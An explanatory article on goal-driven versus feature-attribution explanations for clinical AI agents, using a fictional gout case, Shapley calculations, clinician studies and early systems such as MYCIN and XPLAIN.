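# Goal-driven explanations for clinical AI agents

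## What a goal-driven explanation contains

A goal-driven explanation accounts for what an agent did by naming the goal it was pursuing, what it took to be true, and the plan it was following. People often explain each other's behaviour this way, for example by saying that someone left early because she wanted a seat and thought the train would be full. Artificial intelligence researchers have tried to give software the same ability, including in medicine. A clinical AI agent is a program that pursues a goal in a patient's care over several steps, such as gathering data, choosing a treatment and arranging follow-up. A doctor can't judge such a program's advice very well without knowing what the advice is supposed to achieve.

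### A patient with gout

Suppose a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes wakes up with a hot, swollen, very painful big toe. This is a gout flare, in which urate crystals inflame the joint. The patient's eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is 25. Doctors treat a figure below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease. An AI agent at the practice recommends a reduced dose of colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug, and the GP asks why.

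The patient and the agent are made up for illustration, and the case should not be used to guide treatment. The combination of gout and chronic kidney disease is fairly common, though. *Anakinra versus intramuscular methylprednisolone acetate for gout flares*, a recent trial report, reports that about 24% of people with gout also have chronic kidney disease.

A colleague who had given the advice might answer, "I want this flare gone. The eGFR is 25, so I can't use naproxen. Prednisolone would probably work, but it would push the glucose up, and I'd rather avoid that with the diabetes. So I'm going with colchicine, 500 micrograms twice a day, and we'll check kidney function and urate in a month or so."

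The first sentence states a goal, which is a state the speaker is trying to bring about. The speaker then gives a belief about this patient. It is relevant only because of a second, unstated belief that non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) such as naproxen can injure kidneys that are already weak. The remark about prednisolone, a steroid, expresses a preference between two options that are both still open. Some researchers call such a preference a valuing. The last sentence gives the plan.

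Some of the clinical content is better supported than the rest, and ruling out naproxen has the strongest support. KDIGO (2024), the international kidney guideline group, prefers low-dose colchicine or steroids to NSAIDs for acute gout in chronic kidney disease, though this is a practice point and lacks the evidence grade given to its formal recommendations. In *Ask an expert* (2026), the rheumatologist Edward Roddy flatly tells GPs not to offer NSAIDs to older patients with several conditions of this kind.

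The preference for colchicine over prednisolone has much less behind it. The committee that wrote the gout guideline for NICE, the body that sets clinical guidance in England, found little to separate NSAIDs, colchicine and steroids on most outcomes. In NICE's *Rationale and impact* it adds that no evidence shows whether colchicine or a steroid works better, or is easier to tolerate, in people whose kidney or heart disease rules out an NSAID. It asked for research. What tips the balance here is the diabetes, and the support for that comes from a review by Abhishek and Cipolletta (2025), in *Gout on the acute medical take*. Their table of drug choices has these entries for the three relevant features of the patient:

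| | Colchicine | Steroid tablets | Steroid injection into the joint | NSAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older age (over 65, say) | Caution, reduce dose | Yes | Yes | Avoid |
| eGFR below 60 | Caution, reduce dose | Yes | Yes | Avoid |
| Diabetes | Yes | Avoid | Caution | Yes |

Colchicine is the only tablet not marked "avoid", but the injection isn't marked "avoid" either and looks at least as good on these entries. Doctors often give injections when only one or two joints hurt, though Abhishek and Cipolletta know of no randomised trial that supports the practice, and Roddy recommends that GPs refer patients to a specialist for it. The explanation above doesn't include the agent's reason for not suggesting an injection, which the GP could fairly ask for.

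The sources disagree on the dose. The margin between a helpful amount of colchicine and a poisonous one is narrow, and weak kidneys clear the drug more slowly. *Factors contributing to colchicine toxicity* (2025), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, tells prescribers to halve the dose once creatinine clearance (a close relative of eGFR) falls to 50 or below, and not to use the drug at all at 10 or below. The British National Formulary lets prescribers choose between a smaller dose and a longer gap between doses. Pharmaceutical Press' *Guidance to support the primary care team manage a patient* (2025) describes a 67-year-old with an eGFR of 45, for whom the pharmacist picks the longer gap because the tablets only come in 500 micrograms. Roddy suggests a reduced dose of twice a day for older patients with other illnesses, which is still within the ordinary range of two to four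 times a day. A published dosing table, *Recommended dosage of colchicine according to different levels of renal function*, gives no reduction for a flare even in severe impairment, and only rules out repeating the course within two weeks. BMJ's *Managing gout* (2019), a summary of European recommendations for patients, advises people with kidney impairment not to take colchicine. The sources disagree partly because researchers have little data on how well any of these drugs work in people with an eGFR below 60.

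So the advice is defensible, but some parts of the explanation are more firmly established than others. Excluding naproxen is close to a rule, choosing the recommended drug over prednisolone is a judgement, and the dose depends partly on which country's handbook the prescriber opens. The colleague's wording partly conveys this, with "out" for naproxen and "I'd rather" for the choice over prednisolone. An agent that stated all three with the same confidence could mislead the GP even if every statement were correct.

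### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The colleague's vocabulary has a direct counterpart in software. Programmers give a belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is whatever the agent takes to be true of the patient or the world. In practice it is a data entry, and it may be wrong, as when the eGFR on file is two years old. A desire is a state the agent would like to bring about, and a goal is a desire it is actively pursuing, although many authors use the two words interchangeably. Desires can conflict, but on the stricter usage, the goals an agent holds at one time must be compatible. A plan is a sequence of steps for reaching a goal, with conditions on when it applies. An intention is a goal or plan the agent has committed to.

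The emphasis on commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory of practical reasoning the designers of BDI software borrowed. Bratman holds that desires and intentions both motivate action, but a desire is only one influence among others, while an intention settles what to do. The GP may want to stop the pain, keep the glucose steady and get home by six, and still not have decided what to prescribe. Once the GP has decided on colchicine, he or she stops reopening the question at every step and fits later decisions around that choice.

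An agent's intention can explain steps that its goal alone does not. Suppose an agent whose goal is to stop a patient's flare searches the patient's record for clarithromycin, an antibiotic. The goal doesn't explain the search well. The agent searched because it had committed to using colchicine, and clarithromycin can raise the level of colchicine in the blood. Medsafe rules out combining colchicine with drugs that strongly block its clearance when the patient's kidneys are impaired.

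A BDI agent runs in a loop. It takes in new events, updates its beliefs, works out which plans could serve its goals, commits to one, and carries out a step, then drops any intention that it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil. For the gout patient, the first pass brings in the GP's note about the toe and a laboratory result, and the agent adds the beliefs that there is a flare and that the eGFR is 25. The flare triggers the goal of ending it, for which the agent's library holds, say, three plans. The agent rules out the naproxen plan because its condition on kidney function fails. Colchicine and prednisolone remain, and the agent chooses colchicine because of a stored preference about glucose in diabetic patients. It commits to that plan and sends its recommendation.

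Two days later the patient reports vomiting and diarrhoea. These can be early signs of colchicine poisoning, and Medsafe advises stopping the drug at once, seeking medical advice and waiting at least three days before giving any more. On this pass the agent abandons its intention but keeps its goal, and reconsiders prednisolone.

In the loop, the agent only selects from plans that designers wrote in advance or a separate planning program supplied. If none of these plans is for injecting the joint, the agent never weighed an injection against colchicine, and the correct answer to the GP's question is that the option was not in the plan library.

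Most of such an agent's actions rest on both a belief and a goal, and either can serve as the explanation. *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example when describing a BDI model by Harbers and colleagues. A boy opens a window because he believes someone is outside, or because he wants to see who it is. The agent typically keeps a log of its past beliefs, goals and actions, which a program can use to assemble an explanation when someone asks for one.

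### Reasons and causes

The argument for structuring machine explanations this way comes from psychology. Bertram Malle found that ordinary people usually explain behaviour they regard as intentional by giving reasons, the beliefs and desires in light of which the person acted. They explain other behaviour by giving causes, which bring it about without involving the person's will. A textbook illustration, Macmillan's *Intentional and unintentional behavior*, contrasts two falls. One person slips because of the ice, while another falls on purpose because she thinks the audience will laugh.

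In Malle's scheme, the classification depends on the explainer's view of the act, not an outside observer's. A GP who thinks the agent recommended colchicine on purpose will therefore expect reasons. But if the agent missed a new kidney result because the link to the laboratory was down, the GP will want the cause, and an answer about stopping the flare would sound evasive. A clinical agent will sometimes need to give each kind of explanation, so it has to recognise which one the situation calls for.

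Researchers extended the finding to machines because of an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the same terms they use for human behaviour. Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), discusses this argument. Later experiments found that people do use beliefs and desires to explain what robots do.

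These points about the listener give designers a good reason to phrase explanations in terms of goals and beliefs, but they don't guarantee that the system has internal states matching those terms. A BDI agent does, because programmers put them there. For a program built in some other way, someone has to establish that the explanation matches its internal states.

### What an explanation can aim at

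An explanation of the colchicine advice might aim to report what caused the advice, show that it was reasonable, or get the GP to accept it. A single sentence can do all three, so the aims are easy to confuse.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. A justification explains why an action was reasonable, and it may or may not describe what caused the action. For example, if the programmer had typed the plans into the library in alphabetical order and the agent simply took the first one whose conditions held, it would still recommend colchicine, because colchicine comes before prednisolone. The agent could still display the sentence about blood glucose, which would be a decent justification, supported by Abhishek and Cipolletta, but a false report of the cause. The GP would find out when the next patient had bad kidneys but no diabetes,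 because the agent would still recommend colchicine even though the worry about glucose no longer applied.

An explanation can also be faithful when the decision is bad. For example, an agent might recommend naproxen because its record still holds an old eGFR of 70, and give that figure as its reason. The GP can see that the figure is out of date and correct it, which a polished justification would not have allowed.

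An explanation meant to persuade the GP would differ again. It would dwell on the dangers of naproxen, which are not in dispute, and leave out that NICE's committee had no evidence to choose between colchicine and a steroid in patients like this one. Asking users whether they liked an explanation won't reveal this problem. Hase and Bansal, whose work Sado and colleagues cite, tested how well explanations helped people predict what a system would do, and found that the explanations people considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped.

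Sado and colleagues make a related distinction between transparent and post-hoc explanation techniques. Transparent explanations lay out the steps of the reasoning, and they class explainable BDI agents as transparent. A post-hoc explanation may match the reasoning that led to the decision, but the way it is produced doesn't guarantee this.

### Data-driven and goal-driven research

Goal-driven explainable AI, as Sado and colleagues define it, aims at agents and robots that can justify their behaviour to a lay user. The explanations are meant to help the user understand what the agent is trying to do and what it can and can't do, so that the user can better anticipate failures. Most work on explainable AI is instead data-driven. It tries to account for a trained model's output given its input data, often by feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. Sule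 Anjomshoae and colleagues had earlier drawn the same distinction in a 2019 systematic review of explainable robots and agents.

In 2023, Sado and colleagues called studies of goal-driven explanation "sparse" after searching Google Scholar and ScienceDirect for papers from 2016 to 2020 that introduced a new method and communicated explanations to a user. Healthcare applications appeared from 2016 on, mostly in diagnosis and caregiving. They counted reactive agents, which respond to a stimulus without any model of the world, as goal-driven, so only some of the systems had the kind of beliefs and goals the gout case relies on. For those systems, developers had mostly written the explanatory knowledge by hand or stored logs of the agent's internal states, and most of the methods were too specific to one setting to use in another. The papers all predate the wide use of agents built on large language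 models.

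## How it differs from feature attribution

Feature attribution takes a prediction that a model has already made and divides the credit for it among the inputs. For the colchicine advice, it would produce a short list of numbers showing how much the kidney result, the diabetes and each of the other inputs contributed.

### Sharing out a score

Suppose a trained model scores how suitable colchicine is for someone with a gout flare, from 0 to 100, using only the person's eGFR, age and diabetes status. The 68-year-old scores 84, and a reference patient who is 50, with healthy kidneys and no diabetes, scores 30. An attribution has to account for the 54-point difference.

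To do that, a program creates hybrids of the two patients and has the model score those as well. These scores are fictional but medically plausible:

| Features taken from the 68-year-old | Colchicine score |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| eGFR of 25 | 50 |
| Diabetes | 40 |
| Age | 36 |
| eGFR of 25 and diabetes | 84 |
| eGFR of 25 and age | 50 |
| Diabetes and age | 52 |
| All three | 84 |

The low eGFR has no fixed effect. Giving it to the reference patient adds 20 points, but giving it to a 50-year-old who already has diabetes adds 44, because the two conditions together count against both naproxen and prednisolone. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every order in which the program could switch the features. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, devised it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. For feature i out of n features, the formula is

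φᵢ = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here S is a group of other features that the program has already switched, s is the number of features in that group, and v(S) is the model's score at that point. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when S contains just one of them. For eGFR, then:

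φ = 1/3 (50 − 30) + 1/6 (84 − 40) + 1/6 (50 − 36) + 1/3 (84 − 52) = 27

The same calculation gives 23 for diabetes and 4 for age. The three values add up to 54, as they must. Each extra feature doubles the number of groups. A hospital model with 55 inputs would have about 36 quadrillion groups, so software usually estimates the values. The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which typically averages over many reference patients and shows the results as coloured bars.

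The attribution depends heavily on the choice of reference patient. If the model's developers worked in a diabetes clinic, their reference patient might have diabetes too. The 68-year-old's diabetes would then get 0 points, with 38 for eGFR and 6 for age. Both attributions are correct for the same patient and model.

The 27 points for eGFR are also odd. Poor kidney function makes colchicine more dangerous, which is why the agent reduced the dose, yet here it counts heavily in colchicine's favour. This is probably because it counts even more heavily against naproxen, but naproxen is not an input to the model, so it can't appear in the attribution.

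LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many small changes to the patient's data, records how the output responds, then fits a simpler model to the results and uses that model's weights as the explanation. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies* notes that the weights can depend on how the program makes the changes. A saliency map is a heatmap laid over a scan or photograph to show which regions most influenced the output. With all of these methods, a high value means that the feature influenced the model, not that it caused the disease.

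### The same advice, explained both ways

| | Feature attribution | Goal-driven explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the colchicine advice | Reference score 30, eGFR +27, diabetes +23, age +4, final score 84 | The aim is to end the flare. Naproxen is out because of the kidneys, and colchicine is preferable to prednisolone because of the diabetes. Blood tests follow in a month or so. |
| Input | The model's scores for altered versions of the patient | The agent's beliefs, goals, preferences and plans at the time |
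| Question it answers | How much did each feature move this score? | What is the advice for, and why this drug instead of another? |
| What it leaves out | The purpose, the rejected drugs and the plan | The size of each feature's influence, and how a trained model arrived at a belief |

Suppose the GP discovers that the diabetes entry belongs to another patient. Without it, colchicine scores 50, as the table of hybrids shows. Subtracting the diabetes entry's Shapley value of 23 from the original score of 84 gives 61 instead, because a Shapley value is an average over several comparisons and the GP's correction corresponds to only one of them. The goal-driven explanation is more useful here because it ties the diabetes to a particular judgement. Without the diabetes, naproxen is still ruled out, but the choice between colchicine and prednisolone is no longer settled.

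A developer could make a partial comparison by having the model score prednisolone as well, then attributing the difference between the two scores to the input features. Diabetes would presumably receive the largest attribution. The GP would still have to work out that steroids raise blood glucose and that the agent was trying to avoid this.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) provides a checklist for describing what a system can explain. The checklist lists features separately from beliefs, goals and preferences, and it counts a statement as a preference if it compares alternatives. By that test, the goal-driven explanation contains one preference and the attribution in the table contains none.

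The two approaches differ mainly in what they need from the system. The Shapley calculation used only the eight scores. A lookup table with the same scores would produce the same attribution, even though it has no goals and no concept of glucose. Anyone who can run a finished model can therefore apply SHAP or LIME to it, regardless of how it works inside.

A goal-driven explanation needs goals that the agent used to make its choice, such as those that programmers build into a BDI agent. Winikoff and colleagues rate explanations as highly reliable when a program generates them from the decision-making module or from a log of what it did and considered. If the explanation comes from a stand-in model, they want evidence that the stand-in matches the original.

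Some methods add goals afterwards. In *Intentional policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2026) observe an agent from the outside and estimate how likely each of its actions is to lead to some outcome it might want. They can then calculate how much of its behaviour those outcomes account for. But a person has to propose the outcomes, and nobody has confirmed that the agent wants them. The asymmetry is weaker here but remains, because goals inferred this way are hypotheses about the agent.

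### Both kinds in one agent

Goals do little to explain why a neural network labeled a scan as it did. One could say that a network trained to label scans correctly has that as its goal. But the goal is the same whether the network labels a joint as gouty or infected, so it can't explain why a particular scan got one label and not the other.

A clinical agent may well contain such a network. Suppose the GP sends an ultrasound image of the toe, where urate crystals often appear as a bright line along the surface of the cartilage. A network classifies the image as gout, and the agent adds the belief that the patient has a gout flare. The whole goal-driven explanation depends on that belief. If the GP asks why the agent thinks it is gout, a saliency map is a reasonable answer. If the map highlighted the text in the corner of the image instead of the cartilage, the GP would have reason to distrust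 the belief and the choice of colchicine, even if the agent's goals were sensible. The patient might instead have an infected joint, which can look much the same from the outside and which colchicine does not treat.

Not every belief needs feature attribution. The laboratory calculates eGFR from the patient's creatinine, age and sex with a published formula, so the agent can give the result and its date. When a belief comes from a network, the explanation could include the network's confidence, which is on Winikoff and colleagues' checklist.

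Their paper also describes a working system with this kind of split. In a taxi-scheduling program, one component learns by trial and error which goals to pursue, a conventional planner works out how to reach them, and a neural network carries out the low-level actions. Developers can build reliable explanations by hand from the information the planner keeps, but the neural network provides no explanation of its actions. Winikoff and colleagues would describe such a system on a single form, with notes on which answers apply to which part. If a clinical agent learned how to rank its goals, its planner's records could show that colchicine served the goal of ending the flare, but not why that goal came ahead of another.

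### What attribution has done for clinicians

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that existing explainability methods were unlikely to build trust, provide transparency or expose bias in medical decisions about individual patients, although advocates expected them to. They recommended rigorously testing the models themselves and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use. Some early measurements supported their argument. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which saliency tools were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease.

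Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether explanations help clinicians when a model is biased. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The clinicians judged two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray regions behind each prediction.

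Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without a heatmap and by 4.4 with one. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without a heatmap and by 9.1 with one. The heatmap therefore recovered about 2 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). It may have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point recovery would be well short of the 11.3-point loss. Some heatmaps highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and clinicians still followed the model.

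The clinicians may not have looked closely enough at the explanations, and there is some evidence for this. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated cases with safe and unsafe AI advice. They looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but no more at the explanations next to it. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness were also unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

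*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Attribution featured in 37 of them. Across all methods, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found an improvement, as did 25 of the 33 that measured understanding. Only six studies tested safety experimentally, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Two of those six had positive results, and both used designs that made clinicians weigh similar cases or opposing evidence. The review rates about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because fewer than ten clinicians took part.

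The better attribution studies in the review are mostly discouraging:

- Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The last step was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the maps prompted were wrong.
- Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. Diagnostic accuracy went down as the detail went up, and trust stayed the same.
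- Carlile and colleagues put a model with heatmaps into a working emergency department, where 45 physicians used it to look for COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. The physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

There are exceptions. Liu and colleagues reported better diagnosis at three centres with a system that grades narrowed neck arteries and uses heatmaps. It is also unclear whether attribution is always to blame for poor results. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared SHAP with a rule-based method and a Bayesian network (a kind of probability model) for deciding which COVID-19 patients to admit to hospital. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians went along with the model 86% of the time, even though the cases included deliberate errors, and that they did so with every type of explanation. The review has no category for goal-driven explanations,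 so the weak results for heatmaps are not evidence that goal-driven explanations would do better.

The review covers only imaging. The gout agent's data are mostly test results and diagnoses, and clinicians seem to like attribution for data like these. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, participants saw an attribution, a rule, and a counterfactual (an altered version of the patient whom the model would not have flagged). After each explanation, they rated from −2 to +2 whether it had increased their trust in the prediction. Attribution averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Attribution also led by a small but significant margin on understanding, and it prompted the most changes to participants'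 lists of the five most important features.

Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put attribution first. That seems a reasonable guide to what clinicians like, but the study didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, and the model had flagged all five patients as high-risk. A change to someone's list of important features is an improvement only if the model is right about those features. The result also conflicts with the largest study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, in which 118 people preferred counterfactuals to LIME and another attribution method, though they were not medical experts.

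Cardiovascular professionals interviewed in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised SHAP's bars and colours for giving a quick overview, and one liked that the top feature was the one they would have guessed. Such agreement would be just as reassuring if the model and the clinician were wrong in the same way. Several participants needed to have SHAP values explained. Some wanted the normal range for each test added, which makes sense because an attribution of +27 for eGFR doesn't show whether an eGFR of 25 is low.

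Explaining advice in clinical language seems to make clinicians more willing to accept it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians deciding what blood products to order before an operation. Acceptance was higher with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or the result with SHAP. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) notes that trust and usability scores rose too. These findings do not show whether the clinicians ordered the right amount of blood.

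Better evidence for clinical language comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own than with the AI's predictions alone. The gain was unrelated to their experience. These explanations went beyond plain feature attribution but didn't involve goals.

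### The case for keeping it

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, think critics of feature attribution have gone too far. The critics mainly object that attribution only approximates what the model did. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Hatherley and colleagues reply that doctors rely on human experts' explanations even though these don't reproduce the workings of the experts' brains. An approximation can still help someone predict how a model will behave when its inputs change.

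Hatherley and colleagues also point to an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone. The radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment largely failed to do. Hatherley and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet know what explains the difference.

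A stronger defence of feature attribution is that developers and auditors can use it to find faults before a model reaches a clinic. I think this argument is underrated in debates about bedside use.

*Clinical deployment environments* recommends explanation methods for this purpose, but accepts that they can't show whether a recommendation is correct. A developer is also better placed than a clinician to use them. A doctor who sees one heatmap with a highlighted rib may dismiss it, but a developer who looks through several hundred can notice that the model keeps responding to bone in older patients.

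Feature attribution can only suggest where to look. Adebayo and colleagues, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, found that explanations can miss a model's reliance on irrelevant patterns. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that small changes to the input can alter an explanation, and that two methods can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction. If one map highlights the lungs and another highlights the ribs, the developer still has to test the model on older and younger patients with similar lungs to see whether its predictions differ.

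## Storing the purpose of a clinical action

A goal-driven explanation can use only the purposes that someone has put into the program, and early medical programs mostly lacked them. The programs worked anyway, because a rule that withholds naproxen when the eGFR is below 60 gives the same advice whether or not the program also contains the fact that naproxen can injure weak kidneys. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. If a doctor asks why, such a program can display the rule but not the reason for it, which the rule's writer knew but did not record.

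### Rules without reasons

Stanford researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose infections and choose antibiotics. It stored its medical knowledge as if–then rules and worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it collected the rules that could provide the answer and checked their conditions. Checking a condition could lead to more rules or to a question for the doctor.

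A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY when the purpose of a question was unclear. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether J. Smith is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY displays a rule about whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The second shows that knowing this would help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids. The third displays the rule that led to these questions, under which corticosteroids in a patient with bacterial meningitis point to *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

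The trace is faithful, because MYCIN did use those rules to pursue those goals. But it doesn't explain what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body, such as *E. coli*, can cause an infection. MYCIN's rules included none of this, and Clancey notes that its knowledge base didn't even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The best-known example is a rule in MYCIN against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under 8. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he understood every word of the rule but still did not know why it was correct. The rule exists because the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can also judge when to break the rule, for example if a child has a dangerous infection that nothing else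 would treat. MYCIN could not make that judgement because it had no information about the drug's effect on teeth.

Rule authors also left some of their reasoning implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. The steroid rule checks for meningitis before bacterial meningitis because its author wanted to move from general to specific. Another rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, so that the doctor isn't asked whether a child is an alcoholic. MYCIN just checked the conditions in the order they were listed.

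The program tried the rules themselves in order of rule number, which usually had no medical meaning. A question about alcoholism could come before one about steroids only because the first came from rule 535 and the second from rule 543, and software that always gave doctors a medical reason for the order would have been inventing one in such cases.

### Recording the strategy

Clancey ran into these gaps when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He and his colleagues then built NEOMYCIN, which stores the strategy of diagnosis separately from the medical facts. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a version with 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding, and 74 metarules that determine how the program carries out each task. None of the tasks or metarules mentions medicine,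 and the program fills in the medical details as it runs.

In one example, NEOMYCIN is used to diagnose Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. When it asks whether she has a fever and the doctor types WHY, it answers that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, which is strongly associated with fever. Later it asks whether she has been in hospital recently. This question isn't meant to test for a particular disease, so the explanation is that the program is completing her history and still has some general questions left.

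To produce these answers, NEOMYCIN logs every task it starts, along with what the task was about and which metarule started it. WHY retrieves the condition that made the metarule apply, and HOW retrieves the action the metarule took. NEOMYCIN can therefore explain the task of testing a hypothesis with a sentence about fever and infection at one point and about tuberculosis at another. Users can also ask for the general principle without Mary's details.

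This explains why the system asks a question when it does, which MYCIN often couldn't do. It doesn't explain why fever accompanies infection, and Hasling and colleagues left the reasons behind the metarules for future work. Their trials also suggested that people need to understand the medicine before explanations of the strategy help them much.

### Writing the program from its goals

Like colchicine, the heart drug digitalis has a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program developed at MIT, recommended doses and lowered them for patients likely to be unusually sensitive to the drug.

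In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the adviser and say aloud any questions they had. One asked the reason for a temporary dose reduction. Swartout, answering for the program, said the patient was due to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program's explanation routines couldn't have produced that answer.

The digitalis adviser could give answers that looked like goal-driven explanations. If a doctor typed "why?" when it requested the patient's calcium level, the reply began "My top goal is to begin therapy" and went on to say that one step was to check sensitivities, and that calcium was the current one. Almost all of this is about goals, yet the doctor still doesn't learn what calcium has to do with digitalis. An explanation needs to show how a step serves the goal as well as name the goal.

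Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, dealt with this by having a second program write the adviser and save its working. That program, called the writer, starts from an abstract goal and has two stores of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about what causes what, roughly what a medical student learns from textbooks. The domain principles are general methods for getting things done. For the calcium check, the writer proceeds as follows:

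1. It takes the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds a domain principle for anticipating the toxicity of any drug. The principle includes a pattern to look for, which is a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug. It also includes a method, which is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and otherwise leave it alone.
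3. It searches the domain model for matches. Too much digitalis increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, and this can lead to a lethal rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. High calcium and low potassium also increase automaticity, so both match.
4. It makes a copy of the method for each match, which gives one instruction about high calcium and another about low potassium.
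5. It works out what to do for a patient with both. The principle it uses here makes the two reductions one after the other, but only if neither finding causes the other and their effects at least add up. Otherwise, the patient could get two reductions for one problem. The principle also requires each reduction to be a multiplication, since repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.
6. It keeps breaking goals down until only basic operations remain. In one of Swartout's examples the patient's calcium is 13, which is above the threshold of 11, so the finished adviser multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20.

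The result is a tree with the original goal at the top and the working program along the bottom. Swartout calls it the refinement structure, and it is related to the goal-plan trees used to explain BDI agents. XPLAIN saves the whole tree, along with the facts that matched each pattern. When a doctor types "why?", XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree, moves up to the goal above it, and turns the goal, the matching facts and the step into English.

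Here is what the doctor learns from each program after questioning the request for a calcium level:

| | Old adviser | Adviser written by XPLAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To begin therapy by checking sensitivities | To anticipate digitalis toxicity |
| Medical reason | None | High calcium also increases automaticity |
| What follows | A check of the sensitivity due to calcium | A lower dose if calcium is high, as with low potassium |

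The new answer is short because the doctor has just asked the same question about potassium and read about ventricular fibrillation in the earlier answer. XPLAIN tracks what it has already explained and points out the parallel.

XPLAIN also leaves out steps that would interest only a programmer. The old adviser's account of a thyroid check included adding the thyroid condition to "the reasons of reduction", which was bookkeeping. In XPLAIN, whoever writes a domain principle can mark such steps, and the mark carries over to every copy.

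XPLAIN generates the calcium check and its explanation from the same source. Typing an explanation next to the rule would have been much easier, but Swartout objects that people could then change one and forget to update the other. In XPLAIN, if someone deleted the link between calcium and automaticity and ran the program writer again, both the check and its explanation would disappear. The explanation is faithful in a strong sense because the stated reason is why the check exists, though that reason could still be false.

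It did help expose a false rationale, though. The old adviser multiplied the dose by 0.67 for patients with myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, on the grounds that they were more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to treat myxedema in the same way as calcium, it failed the requirement that effects be additive. This was because, according to the medical literature, myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates, but the heart does not become more sensitive to it. The condition belonged in the part of the program that calculates how quickly the drug leaves the body. A doctor could not have spotted the mistake from the old program's output, because a lower dose looked sensible.

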